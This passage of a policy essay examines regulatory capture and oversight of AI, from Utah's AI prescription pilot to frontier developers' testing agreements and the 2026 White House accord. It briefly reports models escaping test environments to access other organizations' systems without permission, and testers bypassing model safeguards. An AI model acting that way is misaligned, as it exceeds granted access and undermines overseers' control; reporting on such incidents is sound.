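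Companies will probably tell a regulator less if their competitors can read it, which is a reasonable argument for secrecy. But secrecy also hides mistakes from people who might spot them. Members of Utah's licensing boards, for example, spotted a mistake in Doctronic's drug list because it was published. A regulator could protect a model's design and patients' records while still publishing counts of errors, complaints and unfinished requests, which would reveal few trade secrets. The counts that journalists published about Doctronic in October were more informative than some of the percentages the state had released.

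Secrecy does less damage in an FDA pre-submission because the agency reviews the study results before the device goes on sale. TEMPO has no such review before patients use the device, so outside scrutiny of its interim reports would be more valuable. Outsiders can't use the FCA's program-wide figures to connect a particular test with later complaints about the product.

Critics and competitors can read the promise in a published no-action letter, but they also need to know whether the company did what it agreed to do. That was hard to judge in Upstart's case because its testing plan was confidential.

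### Is it better to report more often?

The evidence supports a somewhat different version of the claim that how often a company reports matters less than who selects and pays the checker and whether the checker can inspect raw data.

In Gujarat, auditors made three visits a year under both the old and new rules, but their reports were far more accurate under the new ones. Monthly audits under the old rules would probably have produced more false readings, because the auditors would still have depended on the plants for work. Averaging many reports reduces random errors but not a consistent bias. The CFPB's experience with Upstart also suggests that regular reports achieve little if the regulator doesn't analyze them properly.

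But the experiment didn't vary how often auditors reported, so it can't show that frequency is unimportant. Honest reports are more useful if they arrive quickly. Suppose an AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and a new fault seriously harms 1 patient in 500. If the state stops the service when a monthly report reveals the fault, 2 patients will have been seriously harmed, compared with 24 if the report is yearly. The 24-hour deadline for reporting severe events in Utah's newer pilots is therefore valuable, provided the company looks for those events and admits to them.

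The experiment also can't isolate the effect of who selects and pays the auditor, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. They have only a little separate evidence, on checking and rewarding accuracy. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Tentative evidence also suggests that audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a back-check at one of their clients. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since auditors could have kept the extra money and continued inventing results. A regulator that appoints auditors therefore still needs to check their work.

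Access to raw data may not be enough either. If an auditor never took a measurement, the regulator could not learn the true level of pollution from the auditor's records. The back-checks worked because somebody went to the plant and measured again.

The equivalent in Utah would be for independent clinicians to contact a random sample of patients, ask about their health and compare the answers with their full medical records. The state's plan to have outside organizations examine decision logs is a good step, but it doesn't replace contacting patients. The office approves the evaluators who vet new proposals, though its FAQ doesn't state who pays them. If the companies do, a regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by charging them a standard fee and assigning the evaluators itself.

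The self-disclosure study is a partial counterexample, because companies with clean records seem to have improved while mostly checking themselves. Regulators could reasonably check such companies less, but a company with a new AI product usually has no record. It could build one if the regulator began with many independent back-checks and reduced them only after the results had repeatedly matched the company's reports. Utah, which relaxes its oversight when physicians agree with the AI often enough, could also require evidence that the company's reports are accurate.

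## Does case-by-case dealing lead to regulatory capture?

Accurate reports protect people only if the regulator acts on them. A regulator that has spent months negotiating with a company, and wants the resulting pilot to succeed, may find it hard to act against that company. Regulatory capture is the extreme case, in which the regulator serves the industry.

### How capture happens

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally seek out regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit, because a small group with a lot at stake will outspend a large group whose members each have little. Suppose a safeguard costs one company $2 million a year and saves each of its million customers $3. The safeguard saves more than it costs, but the company would pay up to $2 million to get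 rid of it, while no customer has reason to spend more than $3 defending it.

Negotiating with companies one at a time changes these incentives. If ten similar companies face the same rule and only one lobbies against it, that company pays the whole cost of lobbying but gets a tenth of the industry's gain. A company that lobbies for its own waiver keeps the entire gain, plus an advantage over its competitors. But those competitors have a reason to object, which they wouldn't have if the regulator relaxed the rule for everyone.

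Even honest regulators can drift toward an industry's view without being pressured. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, suggests that they give more weight to people they identify with, look up to or know socially. McCarty (2014), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, adds that regulators often depend on a complex industry for expertise, which makes it hard to disagree with it. An office that negotiates over new AI products is probably more exposed to this drift than most, since the company may know far more than anyone in government about how its product works.

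### What would prove it?

Critics often infer capture from a decision that pleased the industry. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this is too easy, because a company sometimes asks for something that is also good for the public. They want anyone alleging capture to show three things:

- what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough for others to challenge
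- that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's
- that the industry intended this and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation or with a different regulator, from weak capture, where industry influence makes regulation worse but still better than none. Most plausible worries about negotiated agreements concern weak capture. A regulator might secure real safeguards, but fewer than it could have got.

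### Giving a third party power

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite argued that the conditions that help a regulator and a company cooperate, namely repeated dealings, exchanged favors and growing trust, also make capture easier. Banning close contact would lose the benefits of cooperation, so they proposed adding a public interest group to the relationship. The group would get all the information the regulator has, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

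A third party with a seat in the negotiations but no information can't tell whether a deal is bad, and one without the power to act can only complain. Suppose a lax deal is worth $100,000 to a company. If a third party has a 60 percent chance of spotting and overturning it, the deal is worth $40,000 on average, so the company has less reason to pursue it.

The company might try to capture the third party too. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting other groups compete for the role, so that a group that became too friendly with the company could lose it. A group could also be so hostile that it blocks deals that would make people safer.

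### The Utah medical board dispute

Utah's AI office and the Division of Professional Licensing signed the agreement with Doctronic in October 2025. The state's medical licensing board, which advises the Division, was not involved. According to ABC News, board chair Alan Smith told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned of the program when news outlets reported its launch in January. He said the state made clear that the program was going ahead and that the board had no say.

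Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, attended the board's meeting in March. According to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, members objected that Doctronic was renewing prescriptions without seeing patients. They also questioned particular drugs and asked who would be liable for mistakes. Boyd told them that individual physicians couldn't opt out, because it was up to patients whether to use the service. Smith feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths".

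On April 20, 11 of the board's 14 members sent a letter asking the state to suspend the program immediately. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical judgment about side effects, interactions, the dose and whether the drug still works (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Without that judgment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years. The members wanted people with medical backgrounds to review all proposals before launch, and accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override that duty.

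The heads of the AI office and the Division refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's reply, they gave these reasons:

- A physician was still checking every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so they considered the pilot safe already.
- Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state had adopted many of their suggestions.
- The office received monthly reports and could change or cancel the pilot.
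- The board's role was advisory.

They denied that the state had any financial interest in the outcome. They also objected that the members had acted outside a public meeting, contrary to the purpose of the state's open meetings law. In a separate statement to KUER, the department pointed out that the law hadn't required it to consult the board.

The first reason was a good answer to the demand for an immediate halt, and the board's letter hadn't mentioned the physicians' checks. But that reason applied only to the first phase, and the board's main concern was what would happen once the AI worked alone. The second reason is hard to assess because the state's letter didn't include the reviewers' overall conclusions. The board offered no evidence of a financial motive.

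The state would have been wise to consult the board even if it had no legal duty to. More than two months passed between the signing and the January launch announcement. Board members later helped expose problems with the drug list that the state's own reviewers had missed.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed the suspension and argued that an AI office should defer to the board on medical questions. Such deference would go further than Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal because it would replace one dominant decision-maker with another.

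### Whose interests does the board represent?

Stigler's theory also applies to medical boards. Occupational licensing was one of his main examples of regulation that benefits the regulated, since members of a profession can use it to keep out competitors. Doctronic charges $4 for a service that physicians could otherwise provide. All 11 people who signed the letter were physicians or physician assistants, and neither of the board's two public members signed.

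The US Supreme Court acted on a similar concern in 2015, after North Carolina's dental board, which practicing dentists controlled, told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. The court ruled that such a board isn't immune from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it.

There is also evidence that medical licensing can restrict competition without protecting patients. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner et al., 2016) found that the price of a routine child health visit fell by 3 to 16 percent in states that let nurse practitioners work more independently, and found no change in infant mortality or malpractice premiums. But nurse practitioners are trained clinicians, so this doesn't show that the board was wrong about AI.

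Dismissing the board's objections as self-interest would also be unfair. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), the board unanimously ratified the letter at its public meeting in May, with both public members present. Ratifying it there also partly addressed the state's complaint about open meetings. At least one member, William Hamilton, said he welcomed AI in medicine but was worried about how the state had introduced it.

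### From a letter to a working group

At the May meeting, the board also voted to meet jointly with the AI office, and they met in June. Jonathan Olsen, a board member, invited academics and the national federation of medical boards. Judging by the Utah Medical Board's June minutes, the discussion seems to have been constructive, though James Sutton, another member, complained that the state had started with "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this". One of the invited experts, Mark Sendak, is also on the State of Utah's list of its health care advisers, so he wasn't completely independent of the office.

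The board then set up a working group. In its FAQ, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains that the group meets regularly with the office, and that new proposals go to it before approval. The applicant must then revise its proposal in response to the combined comments of the group, other clinical reviewers and the Division. Measured against Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal, the board has made real but incomplete progress:

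| | Medical board at Doctronic's launch | Since the working group began |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Learned of the deal from the news | Sees proposals, with an invitation to review pilot data |
| A seat at the table | None | Comments before approval but doesn't sign |
| Power to act | None | Still advisory |

The group's job is to review evidence and make recommendations to the medical board, according to the slides *AI in Clinical Medicine*. The state can still overrule both the group and the board. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that in October the state approved Nolla Health's acne pilot, the first in which AI can issue initial prescriptions.

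To fill the gap, the state could let the group pause a pilot for 30 days over a specific danger, and require the office to publish its reasons whenever it rejects the group's advice. A veto would be a poor choice because physicians could use it to block competitors. Patients also need their own representative, since physicians and patients don't always want the same thing.

### Has Doctronic captured Utah's regulators?

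The public evidence doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, first because it doesn't settle what the public interest requires. The board stresses the danger of a bad renewal. Doctronic's founders, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*, call the status quo "the biggest risk" because patients go without medicine when they can't get a timely renewal. Both harms count, and the pilot hasn't yet produced the data needed to compare them.

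There is also no clear evidence that policy has shifted in the industry's favor. The original agreement favored Doctronic by setting no pass marks, and the office later agreed to postpone some data collection. But the office has since tightened the agreement in other ways and imposed stricter terms on newer pilots.

The office's draft law of November 24 also seems unlikely to be a product of capture. According to Nonalgorithmic, it would let a patient harmed by an AI acting without prior review recover full damages from any one of the parties that control it, including the developer. Companies usually try to avoid that kind of liability. But such systems could operate only under agreements that the office negotiates, so the draft would also increase the office's own importance.

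Nobody has produced evidence that Doctronic asked the state to keep the medical board out or improperly influenced an official. Doctronic did write its own safety proposal, but that was a normal part of applying.

Some conditions for capture remain. ABC News describes the program's overseers as five AI specialists, none of them doctors, so the state depends on outside clinicians and the company. The legislature has also told the office to protect the public and to foster innovation, so the office may see a failed pilot as its own failure. These are good reasons for a stronger third party, though they don't prove that capture has happened.

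### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The clearest example of what can go wrong is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airplanes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the work of certifying the airplane to Boeing. Under this system, some Boeing employees act on the FAA's behalf and check whether designs comply with its rules. The FAA supervises these employees and makes the final decision, but Boeing pays them. The practice saves the government money and uses knowledge that regulators often lack.

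In its final report on the 737 MAX (2020), the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described how this arrangement failed. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Some employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

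In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, including one about how well the airplane's rudder cables would survive an engine failure.

The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reached similar conclusions in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (2021). The FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The agency then estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but it let the airplanes keep flying while Boeing worked on a solution.

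A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its established process, and recommended keeping delegation with some improvements. This is compatible with the findings of the inquiries that blamed delegation, because the process itself may have been too weak.

This case comes much closer than Utah's to meeting the standard of proof. Hardly anyone disputes that the public interest required a safer airplane, and investigators documented what Boeing did to avoid scrutiny and extra pilot training. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. But deception isn't proof of capture, because a deceived regulator may still want to serve the public. The FAA managers' decisions to overrule their own experts are better evidence of capture.

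Delegation also differs from a negotiated waiver. The FAA kept its safety rules but let Boeing's employees judge whether the company had met them. In a waiver, the regulator relaxes a rule but can still judge compliance itself. Waivers are also usually temporary and limited to one product, while the FAA had relied on delegation for decades. It couldn't have replaced all of Boeing's engineers quickly, so it was hard to punish the company by taking the work back.

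The resemblance is strongest where a waiver leaves the company to check its own work. Doctronic employs the physicians who review its AI, and they too might hesitate to report a problem that could delay the next phase. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and banned companies from interfering with their work. But in 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing's system still made it possible to retaliate against them. Having reviewers work for an employer with no stake in the result may therefore help more than changing who approves them.

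### Fees and future jobs at the FDA

In the early 2020s, industry fees paid for nearly half of the FDA's budget and about two thirds of its work on human drugs. This funding raises a concern about capture, but the application fee doesn't directly reward approval, because a company pays it whether or not the FDA approves its product.

The influence is more likely to come through the terms attached to the fees. Congress renews the fees every five years after the FDA and industry negotiate performance goals, most of which concern speed. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter et al., 2012) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA had disputed the data behind an earlier version of this finding. If the finding is right, deadlines can lead to worse decisions, though deadlines in a fully taxpayer-funded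 agency might do the same.

Faster decisions also help patients. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster approvals under the fee program saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while any additional unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most 56,000. By these estimates, both industry and the public benefited, so the program would not meet the second part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

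Regulators may also be lenient because they hope to work for the industry later. Bien and Prasad (2016) followed FDA staff who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies. This shows that such moves are common, but not that the reviewers were lenient. Companies also hire former officials for their knowledge, and a reviewer could impress a future employer by being demanding.

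*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) provides more direct evidence, finding that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Firm-by-firm safeguard agreements may carry a similar risk, since the official knows exactly which company benefits. Barring officials for a year or two from joining a company they negotiated with would reduce this risk, though it might also make technical experts harder to recruit.

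### What experts on AI policy expect

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on US policy for general-purpose AI. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasized some goals at the expense of others. They most often mentioned these channels of influence:

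| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information policymakers get | 9 |
| Regulators' deference to high-status people in the industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These counts show what a small group of experts had noticed or feared. They don't measure how much influence each channel has, and the study didn't test whether any policy had moved away from the public interest. The study is still a useful guide to where capture might occur. Two of the channels, setting the agenda and managing information, are built into negotiated agreements, because the company usually proposes the product, writes the first draft of the safeguards and supplies the data.

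The researchers recommended more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for research, stricter transparency and ethics rules, and better access for civil society. Many of these measures would also help the kind of third party Ayres and Braithwaite describe, which needs enough expertise and money to challenge the company.

### Are general rules harder to capture?

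Industries lobby over general rules as well. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined about 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments, and found that agencies tended to change their final rules to suit businesses but not other commenters. A lot of influence also comes earlier. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner and colleagues, 2011) found that, before the US Environmental Protection Agency published proposed rules on toxic air pollution, industry had contacted it more than a hundred times as often as public interest groups had.

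A captured general rule can also do more damage than a bad waiver, because the rule applies to every company and may last for decades, while a waiver covers one company and usually expires.

Individual agreements can also be easier to inspect than a long statute, where it can be hard to tell which company benefits from a technical exception. A reader of Doctronic's contract can see which drugs the AI may renew and when physicians stop checking every case. The Utah Legislature requires the AI office to report each year on every agreement it signs.

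But Utah published Doctronic's contract only after signing it, when the terms were harder to change. In federal rulemaking, an agency normally has to publish its proposal and consider public comments first. Utah could do the same by posting each draft agreement for comment for, say, 30 days. Companies would wait a little longer, and the state would have to protect genuine trade secrets, but in Doctronic's case the board's objections to the drug list would have arrived before launch.

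The number of agreements also makes outside review difficult. Outsiders can study one agreement closely, but the office had about 40 proposals awaiting evaluation when it asked the medical board for help. If each became a full proposal of 20 to 50 pages, reviewers would face 800 to 2,000 pages, while each company would need to follow only its own proposal. Standard terms for each type of product would make the task manageable, because reviewers could concentrate on the terms that a company had negotiated differently.

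## What have frontier AI developers agreed with governments?

Utah, the FCA and the FDA negotiate over products that the law already restricts. When frontier AI developers began making promises to governments in 2023, hardly any law restricted the release of their models, so they had no waiver to ask for. They offered early access, tests and audits, presumably hoping for goodwill and lighter regulation. But in June 2026, the US government used export controls to force one developer to take two models offline, and companies now know it could do so again.

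### Early access for government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests frontier models for security risks. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 that give the government access to their major new models before and after public release. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists Google, xAI and Microsoft among the other companies that have submitted models.

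CAISI can report a weakness but can't block a release, and a company that refuses access faces no fine. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the original agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and didn't include every frontier developer.

The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work, also without the power to block a release. Its early experience shows how loosely companies can interpret a voluntary promise. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers supported government testing before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had still not given the institute early access. Cooperation then improved, and the institute tested several major models before their release. In the weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the institute,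 the US government and private testers looked for ways around the model's safeguards.

### What the tests changed

The clearest evidence that these agreements reduce risk is that testers have found weaknesses and companies have fixed them. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to Build More Secure AI Systems* (2025), OpenAI described two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. A skilled attacker could have combined them with other techniques to take over a user's session, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to further fixes.

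Anthropic published a similar account in September 2025. Government testers had found a way around its safeguards that worked so broadly that the company redesigned part of the system instead of blocking that one method.

These were useful improvements, and the companies might otherwise have found the problems much later, or only after an attack. But both accounts come from the companies, which have little reason to publicize weaknesses they did not fix. A fair assessment would require knowing how many problems the testers reported, how serious they were, and how many the companies fixed before release.

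Companies can also release a model despite unfavorable results. In November 2024 the US and UK institutes reported on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had launched a month earlier. The US testers had used publicly known methods to bypass the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The model was much less capable than today's models, so releasing it may have been reasonable.

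Safeguards seem to have improved since then. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts took about 10 minutes to find a general way around the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to find one for the second. They still got around the safeguards of every system they tested. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from government testing, because companies also test their own safeguards.

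### The June 2026 access framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that called for a more formal system of early access. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model".
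- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
- The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organizations such as infrastructure operators can strengthen their defenses early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. The government can therefore have a model for more than 30 days before the public gets it, but the order sets no minimum.

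The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The framework might therefore not cover a model that was unusually helpful for building a biological weapon but unremarkable at hacking. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the order sets no deadline for the government's answer and gives developers little opportunity to challenge a decision.

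Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Yet the case for testing before release is especially strong for these models, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell what companies have agreed to. The order describes what officials were supposed to design. It includes no penalty for a company that breaks its agreement or declines to join, and it states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing.

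### Why Anthropic withdrew two models

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive requiring it to stop every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

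The government's letter gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, apparently from a report by Amazon. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that withdrawing models for such weaknesses would stop nearly all new releases.

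The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. MeriTalk reports that the company had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new filter blocks the method in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

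The government's pressure therefore changed a safeguard in less than three weeks. How much this reduced risk depends on what attackers could have done otherwise. If Anthropic is right that other models offered the same help, attackers could have switched to one of them, while the new filter hindered people repairing software. If the method was more dangerous than Anthropic thought, the withdrawal may have prevented serious harm. Outsiders can't settle this because the government didn't publish its evidence.

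Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the department that ordered the suspension, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did hold that view of the old safeguards, this favors the company's account, and the government should explain why it still considered a suspension necessary.

*Transformer*'s "Washington made a frontier AI model disappear" criticized the decision as arbitrary because it didn't follow a formal test or an agreed threshold. Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

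### GPT-5.6 and the charge of licensing

Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. The company had already shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, it began on June 26 with a preview for a small group of partners, whose participation it disclosed to the government. Chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI had planned to give everyone access that day. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

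No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market, so refusing the request would have been risky. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare). He argues at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one.

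The licensing label fits the GPT-5.6 release fairly well, since OpenAI waited for the government's approval before releasing the model. But one export-control order and one delayed launch don't establish that every developer now needs permission. A real licensing law would also specify which models need approval, how long the decision takes and how companies can appeal.

Groups with very different politics share some of these concerns. The left-leaning Center for American Progress fears that a president could favor allies or punish critics, although it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The free-market James Madison Institute warned that a regulatory choke point would become a tool of political power. It preferred a voluntary arrangement, with companies giving CAISI access a few weeks before release.

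A background threat can make a company accept stricter safeguards, but this one is unusually vague. A developer that doesn't know which test result would lead to a withdrawal can't focus on passing that test, so it has more reason to stay on good terms with officials, which may not make its models safer.

The delay itself could have helped by giving trusted partners time to use GPT-5.6 to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers got access to the model. To judge whether the 12 days helped, the government would need to report how many serious flaws the partners fixed in that time and compare that number with how many they would have fixed anyway.

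### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from breaking into other systems.
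2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The clause about models breaking into other systems addresses a problem that had already occurred. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

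The original text gave no deadlines. After a meeting on December 3, the White House published these dates, as listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
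| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

A company can meet the audit deadline by signing a contract. Stan notes that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The clauses quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also don't require companies to publish the auditors' findings.

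The companies choose their own auditors, an arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat. They also set the internal standards. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", which doesn't establish whether the standards are strict enough. If a company's standard is to investigate within 30 days any attempt by a model to leave its test environment, an auditor could truthfully report that the company always met this standard, even though 30 days is far too long to wait.

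The accord creates no new legal requirements and names no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms similarly. The signatories accepted that Congress or regulators might eventually turn the measures into law. Until then, the main pressure to comply comes from public opinion, customers, and the possibility that the government will use its other powers.

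### Did companies keep earlier promises?

The accord resembles commitments that the Biden administration obtained three years earlier. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their systems internally and externally, share information about risks and protect their models from theft, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) confirms that 16 companies had joined by July 2024, Apple most recently.

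Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into a detailed checklist and gave credit for actions the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over 50 percent. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven companies got zero in that area, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

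Some companies that scored zero for protecting model weights may have had good security that they didn't describe, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, and others had no frontier model to protect. The study measures what the public can confirm about companies' promises, and the public could confirm very little about the protection of model weights. The researchers recommend more specific commitments and disclosures that others can verify.

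A second set of promises came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish frameworks explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in February 2025. By December 2025, the research organization METR counted 12 companies that had published such policies, a majority of the signatories. The 12 include most of the leading US developers, but many of the other signatories missed the deadline.

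Even leading developers missed deadlines. xAI had only a draft ready in February 2025. It promised a final version within three months but didn't publish one until August.

In Seoul, Google agreed to be open about how it assessed its models. In March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limitations, and published a short one about three weeks later. A group of 60 British politicians called this a breach. Google regarded the first version as experimental and said that it was honoring its commitments. Both readings were defensible because the agreement didn't define what counted as a release.

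These cases suggest that public promises change what companies do, particularly when the task is easy to check, such as publishing a document. Without the Seoul deadline, several of the frameworks would probably have appeared later or not at all. Companies have a much weaker record on costly measures that outsiders can't see. The accord's first deadlines are mostly for tasks that are easy to check. Its internal controls matter more for safety but are harder to verify.

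### What stays hidden

In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the access framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

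Some secrecy is sensible because if the government published its cyber tests in full, developers could train models to do well on them and attackers could learn which methods the government considers most dangerous. But publishing the list of participating companies, the time limits or the dispute procedure would create neither risk. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests combining the threshold for coverage, whether public or classified, with checks on how a company releases a model and whether later training has changed what it can do.

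Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute could lose early access to US models, and developers would lose a tester that has found weaknesses in their safeguards.

Outsiders also depend on what companies' employees are allowed to tell them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported sharply different accounts from the two sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

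OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator of OpenAI's models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

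Public information isn't enough to decide who is right. A company has legitimate reasons to control sensitive data, and an employee could mishandle it while raising a real safety concern. Still, the dispute shows a gap in the accord. Outside auditors often learn about problems from staff, but the quoted clauses don't say what employees may tell an auditor and don't protect them if the company objects.

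### Duties that don't depend on a deal

Two laws now impose safety duties on large developers whether or not they have signed an agreement. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties took effect in August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

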